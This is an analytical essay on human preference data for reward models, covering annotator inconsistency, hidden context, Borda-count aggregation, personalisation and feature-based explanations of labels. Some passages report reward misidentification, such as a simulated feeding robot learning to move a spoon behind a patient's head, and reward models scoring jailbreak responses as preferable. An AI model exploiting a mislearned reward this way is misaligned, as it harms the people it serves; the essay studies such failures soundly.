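In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven variants of each starting prompt, graded from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and kept at most two per starting prompt, so prompts that look alike may differ in harm by design. The similarity search found seven pairs, and one researcher judged three of them equivalent and four different. The count of 240 covers all seven. In the four pairs judged different, 27% of annotators' ratings put the more harmful prompt more than 15 points above the other. The paper's appendix treats these ratings as correct, but the 36% figure includes them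 as inconsistent.

Even the three equivalent pairs are not equally close in meaning. One pair asks two different, though harmless, questions: which degrees are most common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and where its chief executive went to college. The other two pairs are closer. Two requests for ways to bypass a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average harm scores of 79.6 and 64.7. Constructed preference predicts this kind of shift in one direction, provided the requests really are equally dangerous. Two questions about finding security flaws in an app received nearly the same average, 48.2 and 49.3, but 22% of annotators gave them scores more than 30 points apart. That looks more like noise in individual ratings than a shared reaction to the wording. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, which would show how much scores vary when the wording stays the same.

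Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. The measure of consistency behind this result compares how much an annotator's scores vary within a theme, such as child harm or privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of the same person's scores. It does not test whether an annotator gives similar prompts similar scores. A theme can include both mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who carefully tells them apart will look less consistent than one who rates everything in the theme very harmful. This could also explain why the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, which the researchers interpret as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency.

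The 18.6% seems to combine the results of two opposite filters. In simulated panels of five, keeping only the more consistent half of annotators flipped the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half flipped it on 11, for a total of 28 (18.7%). Some of these flips would probably happen after removing any half of the annotators, because many prompts in PluriHarms are borderline by design. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many.

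### What a weak tendency is worth

Defenders of random utility can accept that people often change their answers and still use the data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for preferences that are weak but real, such as choosing A over B in 75% of contexts. A single choice by such a person contradicts their preference a quarter of the time. The majority of five independent choices does so about 10% of the time, and the majority of nine about 5%. A reward model can benefit similarly from learning from many related pairs. Random answers from people with no preference weaken the tendency in the data but, like random label errors, don't reverse it.

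A group's overall preferences can be stable. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), annotators compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses. The researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the group's preferences from each half. The reliability of these estimates was 0.975 when the advertisements were labeled and 0.966 when they weren't. A second sample collected in the same way would probably give nearly the same overall preferences, even if individual annotators chose inconsistently.

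The words "in the same way" matter here, because both halves came from the same interface and similar working conditions. If the interface pushed everyone towards the same answer, both halves would contain the same bias and still agree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe when averaging fails. They let the probability of a choice depend on the annotator's state, such as stress or attention, so that the data reflect an average over states:

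P(A over B) = average over states s of P(A over B in state s)

Collecting more labels averages out the effects of tiredness, stress and similar states if those effects are independent and centred on a stable preference. But if a common state keeps pushing choices in one direction, more labels only measure the shifted average more precisely. Suppose annotators prefer a careful answer 60% of the time when rested and 30% when tired (figures invented for illustration). If half the labels come from tired annotators, the careful answer wins only 45% of comparisons, and a reward model will rank it below its rival however many labels the developer collects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis and have no data on how far stress changes preference labels. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling.

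Question format is a better documented source of such shifts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work in which preferences inferred from ratings differed significantly from those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI annotators. Collecting more labels in a single format would not reveal this difference.

Checking for inconsistency need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a project in which five annotators make 2,000 judgements each, at $0.50 per judgement. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgements, which raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. The developer could then estimate the overall repeat rate to within about four percentage points, compared with at least eleven in the memory study. Rewording half of the repeats, or reversing the order of their responses, would also give a first estimate of how many answers change because of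 the wording or order, at no extra cost.

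## Disagreement over atypical people and atypical choices

Some disagreement would remain even if annotators made no mistakes and always repeated their choices, because people want different things. A person can have unusual tastes, like a reader who wants one-line answers when most people want detail. A person can also choose out of character, as when someone who usually prefers short answers wants every detail for a report they are writing that day.

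### Wrong about the same people every time

Suppose 60% of people always choose the shorter of two good answers and 40% always choose the longer one (figures invented for illustration). A reward model given only the answers does best by scoring the shorter one higher, which makes it right 60% of the time. More labels would make the estimate of the 60:40 split more precise but would not raise this accuracy. The errors all fall on the same 40% of people, whose choices the model always gets wrong. A model also given each person's group could predict every choice correctly.

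Suppose instead that each person wants the shorter answer on 60% of occasions. The pooled model is again right 60% of the time, but it is wrong equally often for everyone, so identifying the person doesn't improve its predictions. It would need information about how the occasions differ, such as what report the person has to write.

Recommender system researchers met this problem early, because many of these systems predict a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. They called users who resemble nobody "grey sheep". Gras, Brun and Boyer tried to find such users in a public dataset of film ratings before making any predictions (*Identifying Users with Atypical Preferences to Anticipate Inaccurate Recommendations*, 2015). The usual measure was the average distance between a user's ratings and each film's average rating. It wrongly flagged strict raters and people who watch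 films that divide opinion, so the researchers subtracted each user's average from their ratings and gave divisive films less weight.

Of the most atypical 6% of 821 users, more than three quarters were among the quarter of users with the largest prediction errors. The atypicality measure still missed half of the users with the very largest errors. It would also flag someone who rates films erratically, so a high value doesn't prove unusual taste.

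Gras and colleagues also describe an earlier attempt to train a separate recommender for atypical users. Predictions improved for the other users but not for the atypical ones, presumably because atypical users also differ from one another. The 40% in the example above are an easy case because they all want the same thing.

### What a single score learns from a mixed population

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the model. The chooser's identity is one example, and so is the occasion, so the term covers both forms of atypical behaviour. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

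Borda count of A = average, over the other responses B, of the share of people who choose A over B

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. The best-fitting model then predicts each response's average win rate exactly. A higher score raises a response's predicted win rate against every other response, so a response that wins more often on average must get a higher score.

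A model that ranks responses by Borda count, their average win rate against the others, follows the majority when there are only two responses but can contradict it when there are three. Suppose 60% of people rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one third, while 40% rank medium first, long second and short third. The short answer beats each rival 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. The medium answer beats the short one 40% of the time and the long one always, so its count is 70%. The model therefore scores medium above short and predicts that about 42% of people will choose short over medium, when 60% do.

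Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer long answers to medium ones, the short answer would rank first.

Differences in taste can also produce cycles like those in the design data, which no set of scores can fit. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Each person is consistent, yet two thirds choose A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A. A Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, so its predictions are no better than chance, while separate predictions for each pair would be right two thirds of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that better features can expose more of these cycles, because conflicts between answers are hidden when the features don't distinguish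 those answers. In its experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, features of intermediate detail often gave the best fit.

### Popular choices and average benefit

A Borda count can also favour a response that does less good on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of people, who value summaries as follows.

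| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count if people always choose what they value more | 42% | 67% | 42% |
| Borda count if each type chooses with Bradley–Terry noise | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary wins although its average value is the lowest. With the noisy choices that Shirali and colleagues assume, its lead is so small that a developer would need roughly 100,000 labels on a single pair to detect it. It is also debatable whether medium is the wrong answer, since it is the only length that gives everyone some value.

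The conflict arises because a choice shows which option a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grants, which helps most users slightly and harms a few badly.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a numerical example of such a case. An option has a value of 1 for 70% of people and −M for the other 30%. If M is 3, the average value is −0.2, yet people still choose the option 52.6% of the time. If M is 10, the average value falls to −2.3, but people still choose the option 51.2% of the time. The minority's loss more than triples, but the option's share of choices barely changes because the minority already rejected it nearly every time when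 M was 3.

The result can also depend on which other responses the developer sampled. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half of people value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has a higher average value than the first, 5 against 4.5. When the third response, which is nobody's favourite, makes up 2% of the sample, the model ranks the second response highest. At 4%, it ranks the first highest. Collecting more labels from the same sample wouldn't change this.

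Differences between people don't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it matches the ranking by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, which is roughly what random inconsistency would produce. Aouad and colleagues assume only that the deviations are symmetric, so that the majority favours the option with the higher average value in every pair. Their method trains the model to predict which option the majority prefers, rather than the exact win rates. In a simulation with artificial personas modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

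Average value is a debatable goal because it requires comparing how strongly different people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also measured the effect of hidden context in HH, where a model trained on all the labels has no information about which ones were about helpfulness and which about harmlessness. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels alone matched 72.6% of helpfulness choices. Adding the harmlessness labels lowered this to 68.2%. The combined model also scored the harmful response higher for 25% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards), compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels alone.

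As a remedy, they propose predicting a range of scores for each response. A wide range indicates that the choice depends on information the model doesn't have. Ranking responses by the low end of the range reduced the jailbreak figure to between 13% and 20%, depending on the version, and helpfulness accuracy was about 66%.

### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* examines how much of the disagreement in real preference data comes from differences in taste. It uses MultiPref, which has four annotators for each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who found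 it significantly better.

The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair can have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
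| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Views on what the chatbot can do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The paper concludes that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error, because factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of them. Yeh, Tao and colleagues similarly traced most disagreement between the relabellers in their study of HH labels to differences between people.

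The researchers didn't ask the annotators for their reasons, though. An annotator may choose the shorter answer because they like brevity or because they didn't finish reading the long one, and the researchers would record a disagreement about length in both cases. The last row of the table counts pairs in which a response contained a mistake, which some annotators may have missed and others noticed but forgiven, so it doesn't measure annotator error either.

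These disagreements also do not have to come from lasting differences between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from HH in two ways, by rating each response separately and by comparing the two directly. Two students judged each pair, and they could say that they had no preference. A student's two verdicts on the same pair matched 60% of the time. Two different students' verdicts matched 59% of the time when they compared the responses directly, and 54% when the researchers inferred the preference from ratings. Changing the format therefore changed the verdict about as often as changing the student did, though some of the differences between a student's two verdicts were probably ordinary inconsistency.

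Standard reward models don't identify which pairs divide people. Given one pair that divided people and one that didn't, the Bradley–Terry models in *Diverging Preferences* picked out the divisive one 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that predict a range of scores did so 58% to 65% of the time. Their pairwise accuracy was about the same as the Bradley–Terry models', since a model can predict that people will split on a pair without predicting which side a given person will take.

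### Experts and crowd workers

The labels could also depend on whom a developer hires. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of the 10,461 pairs. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, selected the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. On another 14.4%, one group preferred a response and the other called a tie. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum, because pairs with this much agreement are probably easier than the rest.

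Two groups of two can disagree by chance, so these figures don't establish that experts and crowd workers have different tastes. Suppose every annotator chooses the more popular response 65% of the time, chooses the other 20% of the time and calls a tie otherwise. Any two annotators then agree on 48.5% of pairs, close to the 49.9% for MultiPref's experts. When both groups are unanimous, they name opposite winners 14% of the time and differ at all, counting ties, 23% of the time. Groups with identical tastes could thus produce disagreement on the scale that Jha reports. Comparing the experts and crowd workers with randomly mixed groups would show whether they disagree more than they would by chance.

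Three LLM judges all agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, which is somewhat better evidence of a real difference. The same gap could appear if the crowd labels were less noisy than the expert labels. Jha considered noise as an explanation but dropped it because the gap was smallest for the most consistent judges.

The six language models in MultiPref ranked in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used. Changing the group moved their win rates by up to 2.8 points, but most of the models were far enough apart that this did not affect their order. Jha estimates that shifts of this size would change at least one model's position in 28% of six-model rankings and 86% of ten-model rankings. Even a stable ranking gives developers little reassurance about a reward model, because reward models are trained on individual labels.

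### Demographics and judging styles

Prolific reports that demographics such as age, country or education explain only about 1% of how people judge in HUMAINE, but this figure refers specifically to how much people write in their optional comments. For how people reach a verdict, Prolific reports an association with demographics of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is also very weak.

Groups can still rank models differently. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which presents the HUMAINE method, found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. These findings are compatible with the weak association. If 51% of younger people and 49% of older people prefer one model to another, knowing someone's age hardly helps to predict their vote, but the two groups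 rank the models in opposite orders.

Prolific found a clearer pattern in how people combine their judgements. In about 42% of votes, the comparisons on the four qualities favoured the overall winner with at most one tie. In another 41%, some favoured the winner and the rest were ties. In the remaining 17%, at least one comparison went against the winner, so the participant made a trade-off.

Prolific divided these patterns further and found that people repeated their own pattern 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, even when the chatbots and topics changed. It grouped 2,386 frequent participants into five types, including people who usually see one clear winner and people who prioritize trust.

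This is evidence of a stable personal trait, but that trait may not be a preference for certain kinds of answers. Someone who hurries through the form and marks the same chatbot on every question will also repeat a pattern. Prolific also can't use the pattern of a vote to predict that vote, because it works out the pattern from the completed form.

### Whether personalisation helps

In the example with short and long answers, knowing the person's group raised accuracy from 60% to 100%. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personalised reward models, seems to show a similar gain. It started from 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the person asking wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Without the criteria, the best model tested, also Gemini-3-Flash,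 picked the response that met them 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. With the criteria, it picked correctly in 97.8% to 99.1% of pairs.

The users never chose between the responses, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well personalisation predicts human choices. The near-perfect score mainly shows that a model can check a response against the criteria used to write it. Even the score without the criteria partly reflects general quality, because human raters gave the intended responses about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4.

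In practice, a developer has to infer a person's criteria from their history. When Ma and colleagues added ten related questions from the person's past to the input, standard reward models became less accurate. When another model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often improved slightly on it.

Results on real people's choices are more modest. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses choices by Arena visitors and PRISM participants. Language models that saw a person's earlier preferences but had no special training matched 56% to 59% of that person's choices. Ordinary reward models fine-tuned on preference data matched 63% to 71%. On these data, learning what people in general prefer helped more than seeing one person's history.

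In HUMAINE, neither participants' profiles nor their past judgements helped predict which chatbot they would pick, but their past judgements did help predict whether they would call a tie. Given one vote that was a tie and one that wasn't, the predictor correctly identified the tie 65% to 70% of the time with the past judgements, compared with 56% without them.

The small amount of data on each person may be part of the reason. HUMAINE has about two decisive votes per participant. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests a method for learning new users' preferences from a few examples. It has only about six conversations per person from PRISM, split between training and testing. Its other dataset has about 3,750 labelled pairs per person, but covers only 40 people.

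However, even a short history of a person's choices should help if people fall into clear groups. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and everyone chooses according to their preference 75% of the time. A model with no information about the person is right 55% of the time. One earlier choice by the same person raises this to 62.5%, and six raise it to about 70%, close to the maximum of 75%. Prolific's failure to find any gain is therefore evidence against large, simple groups like these.

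It is weaker evidence against subtler differences. Participants talk about whatever they like, so a vote on a recipe may reveal little about what the same person wants from legal advice. Grouping people did reduce the error in the lottery study by Fudenberg and colleagues, but that task was easier because all the questions were of the same type.

Personalisation can also make a model worse at predicting out-of-character choices. If someone who nearly always wants long answers asks for a short one because they are on a train, a personalised model will confidently predict the wrong choice, while the pooled model from the first example will be right by luck. The personalised model would have to learn when the person's usual taste doesn't apply, and a handful of past choices may not include any exceptions.

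## Choices based on meaning that the model does not capture

People sometimes choose based on semantic patterns that a preference model does not score. For example, someone choosing between two abstract prints may pick the one whose blotches look like a face. A model that scores symmetry and colour can predict this choice only by luck. Similarly, someone who asks for a running plan may pick the answer that allows for their weak knee, while the reward model scores length and tone.

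A choice based on meaning that the model does not capture is not a user error, because the person has a reason for it and would stand by it. Such a choice can also be typical. If most people see a face that the model does not capture, and choose based on it, the model will disagree with most people.

### Shared and private meanings

The psychologists Vessel and Rubin asked people to choose between pairs of images. According to *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, each person's preferences were consistent, but people agreed with each other much more about real-world images than about abstract ones. Vessel and Rubin's explanation, given in *The Development of Shared Liking of Representational but not Abstract Art*, is that most people have similar experiences of beaches and dog walks, so pictures of them bring similar thoughts to mind, while an abstract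 image suggests different things to different people.

*Prediction of beauty and liking ratings for abstract and representational paintings* adds that the finding rules out theories of beauty that refer only to attributes of the image. That seems too strong, because real scenes may also differ from each other more clearly in light or colour, which would raise agreement even if meaning had no effect.

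Faces and abstract art show a similar contrast. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women rated 100 faces and 100 abstract artworks. Private taste accounted for 75% of taste in the artworks and 40% in the faces. If private meanings are part of the reason, some choices about abstract art are based on meaning but differ from most people's, and a model would need information about both the viewer and the artwork to predict them.

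Designers sometimes choose to leave meaning out of a model. *PreferThinker* (2025) describes a system that uses a profile of a person's taste in art style, colour, medium, saturation and detail to predict which image they will prefer. Someone who always picks dogs over cats would get a profile that omits the reason. The technology can capture preferences of this kind. In *PrefGen* (2025), researchers built artificial preference histories in which the liked and disliked photographs showed different breeds of dog, and their image generator then produced dogs of the preferred breed.

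### The cost of a missing feature

Suppose a feature that the model lacks decides 20% of pairs and is unrelated to anything the model scores. On those pairs the model is right half the time. If it is right on 90% of the others, its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

Suppose 20% of pairs depend on a feature that the model does not capture. If the model agrees with human choices on 50% of those pairs and 90% of the others, its overall agreement is 82%. Capturing the missing feature perfectly would raise overall agreement to 92%, while improving the model on the other pairs from 90% to 95% would raise it only to 86%. More labels of the same kind would not improve agreement on the pairs that depend on the missing feature.

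The loss in accuracy depends on how the missing feature relates to the ones the model has. If the model prefers the answer that fits the person's situation in 80% of the affected pairs, overall accuracy is 88%. If it prefers that answer in only 30% of them, because fitting answers tend to be short and the model scores long ones higher, overall accuracy falls to 78%.

The model treats these choices as noise. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020), which is about learning what routes a user wants a robot to take, acknowledges that users may consider features outside the model. It therefore assumes a fixed probability that the user picks the route the model predicts rather than the other one. Such a model can estimate how often it will be wrong, but it does not distinguish a user who has an unmodelled reason from one who answers carelessly.

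### A surface feature that stands in for the reason

A model can also do well in testing without capturing why people choose as they do. Suppose people always pick the answer that fits their situation, and in the training data this is the longer answer 85% of the time. A reward model that scores only length will match 85% of choices in any test drawn from the same source. If a new chatbot writes equally long answers whether or not they fit, the model will match only about 50% of choices. Researchers call it *causal confusion* when a model relies on something that accompanies the cause of a choice instead of the cause itself.

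*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with three simulated robots. The researchers wrote a true reward function for each task, used it to label pairs of recorded behaviours, and trained a reward model on 52,326 of these labels. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

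| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the true reward favours a small distance between spoon and mouth. In nearly all the recordings the spoon approached from the front, so this distance shrank along with how far the spoon was in front of the mouth. The reward model learned to favour low values of the second measure, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head.

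The number of labels makes the training data look more varied than it probably is. It is exactly the number of pairs among 324 recordings, so the reward model probably learned from a few hundred behaviours, each compared with every other. If two quantities always vary together in those recordings, more comparisons among the same recordings can't separate them.

In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model. The robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. It still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, because the reward model gave too much weight to distance and to irrelevant details such as a joint angle. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. The failure therefore came from the reward model, which couldn't learn what the labels were about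 without observing the food.

A feature can also be missing in practice when the model could compute it from its input, though strictly speaking this is model error. In the scratching task, the reward model had the position and force of the robot's hand, but the robot kept failing even with more data and a larger network. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added an explicit signal for a completed scratch.

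These experiments used small networks and no human labels, but reward models for language have similar faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence, and towards the style of particular language models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language among the likely mechanisms behind one reward model's scores. Training on data designed to counter such cues made three reward models more resistant to them and left their general ability largely unchanged.

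Tied pairs may also help. If people call a long and a short answer equally good, that is evidence that length didn't matter to them. Developers who drop ties before training lose this evidence. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses how tied pairs change a model's reliance on features such as length.

### Same words, opposite opinions

Text embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, are a clear example of surface similarity being used in place of meaning. Two texts with similar embeddings are usually about similar things. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tests whether the same person would also endorse both. It uses 11 datasets in which people wrote an opinion on a public issue and then rated other statements. For each pair of statements that a person rated differently, the one that the embedding model placed closer to the person's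 own text counted as the model's choice.

The similarity lead of the endorsed statement has two parts:

lead = lead from shared stance + lead from shared wording

People who hold the same opinion often express it in similar words, so the two parts usually have the same sign and their effects can't be separated in ordinary data. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite 875 real opinions in two ways. One version kept the opinion but changed the wording, and the other kept most of the wording but reversed the opinion. For example, one person wrote that "it" should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Replacing "legal" with "illegal" produced a version more similar to the original (0.87) than a reworded call for secular legislation was (0.82).

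The researchers then trained each embedding model on other synthetic examples of this kind. The table shows how often each model picked the right statement before and after this training.

| Embedding model | People's ratings, before | People's ratings, after | Rewritten pairs, before | Rewritten pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
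| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Blair and colleagues conclude that the models' apparent success on real ratings comes almost entirely from wording. Their results support a weaker claim, that wording outweighs stance when the two conflict sharply. GPT-4o made the wording conflict as strong as possible, and stance could still contribute on real pairs, where the conflict is milder. Also, nobody voted on the rewritten statements. In the table, training changed accuracy on the rewritten pairs by 19 to 52 points but accuracy on people's ratings by less than four, so an ordinary test on those ratings would miss most of the change.

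The embeddings already contained information about stance. Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes on each topic to learn which combinations of the embedding's numbers mattered. Accuracy then reached 77.6% on real ratings and 81.1% on the rewritten pairs. The similarity measure had given equal weight to everything in the embedding, including style.

### Finding the features behind a dataset's labels

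Many attempts to explain preference data start from a fixed list of features. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had a language model explain each label with features from a list of 25, covering matters such as style, tone and harmlessness. If the real reason for a label isn't on the list, the language model has to give a listed feature instead.

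In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead learn the features from the data. They convert both responses in a pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other, which gives 1,536 numbers describing how the responses differ. A sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these numbers from 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active on a typical pair. The researchers give a language model five pairs on which a feature is strongly active, and it describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". They keep the description only if it also fits other pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature relates to people's choices, with the difference in response length held constant.

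The first steps don't use the labels, and they show which preferences a dataset could measure. If both responses to every prompt are secular, the labels can't show whether annotators would prefer a religious one, however many labels there are. Annotators for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, got the same instructions, but the responses they judged vary in different ways. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and vary mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses come from one model that was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they vary more in content.

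Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists some of the features they found.

| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
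| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 points |

HH annotators preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, while Arena visitors voted against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Mixing the two datasets therefore gives a reward model contradictory labels. Movva and colleagues flipped the 1,000 Arena labels on which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the modified data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The visitors had probably meant their votes, so flipping the labels overruled their preferences rather than correcting mistakes.

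The result for sustainability shows how a reward model can learn a surface pattern from choices based on meaning. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability had nothing to do with what the person had asked, so the annotators apparently disliked the irrelevance. A reward model could instead learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who had asked about it.

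The 32 features give about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that a fine-tuned reward model achieves. The rest must come from patterns the features don't cover. The features are also only correlated with choices, so a feature that predicts choices may just occur alongside the one that influences them. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches for surface patterns in a similar way, found none among 95 candidates in the part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark that tests precise instruction-following. This could mean that no such pattern exists or that the search's vocabulary can't express it.

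### Whether people can correct the model

If the data don't reveal why a person made a choice, a developer could ask them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives an example of why this might help. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet, and a standard preference model has no grounds for treating one as a more plausible reason than the other.

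The researchers had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in a sample of pairs, then condense these into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and action intensity for films. They then found the direction in the embedding that corresponds to each dimension. They tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. A small model learned from each person's 20 choices how much each dimension mattered to that person.

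Using the named dimensions instead of ten random directions raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Part of this gain comes from better compression of the differences between options. The ten directions along which the options vary most, which a standard statistical method finds without reference to meaning, predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions did. The named dimensions were still better at predicting choices in dilemmas.

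Some participants could also correct the model. After each choice, they saw three inferences about their taste and could keep each one, remove it, or change its strength on a scale from "skip" to "love".

| Type of correction | Accuracy on dilemmas | Accuracy on films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The 0.7-point loss is small enough to be due to chance. Yet people in that group clearly preferred the taste profile with their corrections over the one without. People's approval of a description is therefore poor evidence that it predicts their choices.

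Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived dimensions for chatbot responses, but didn't test them on people. Those dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas, so the gains may not carry over to reward models.

### Whether stated reasons are true

In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and invent explanations afterwards. This view fits the participants who justified choices they had never made after an experimenter swapped the responses. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) offers more recent support. Fifty office workers made 750 comparisons between emails, each time picking the one for which they would rather have an AI draft. The 16 emails varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the sender's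 importance, and whether the request was routine.

When participants afterwards ranked the four attributes by how much each had mattered, urgency had the best average rank (2.06), closely followed by effort (2.18). In their choices, how strongly they wanted help correlated with effort (0.60), but its correlation with urgency was about zero. A rule that weighted the attributes by participants' own rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on observed behaviour.

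Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. Effort ranked a close second. With only 16 emails, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. Urgency may also work in both directions, since participants wanted help more with urgent routine emails than with urgent novel ones, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap between the best and worst rules is 27 of the 750 comparisons. The behavioural weights also appear to come from the same comparisons that tested them.

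The best evidence on the other side is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights fitted to each person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists who read a description of the home studies had predicted 0.44.

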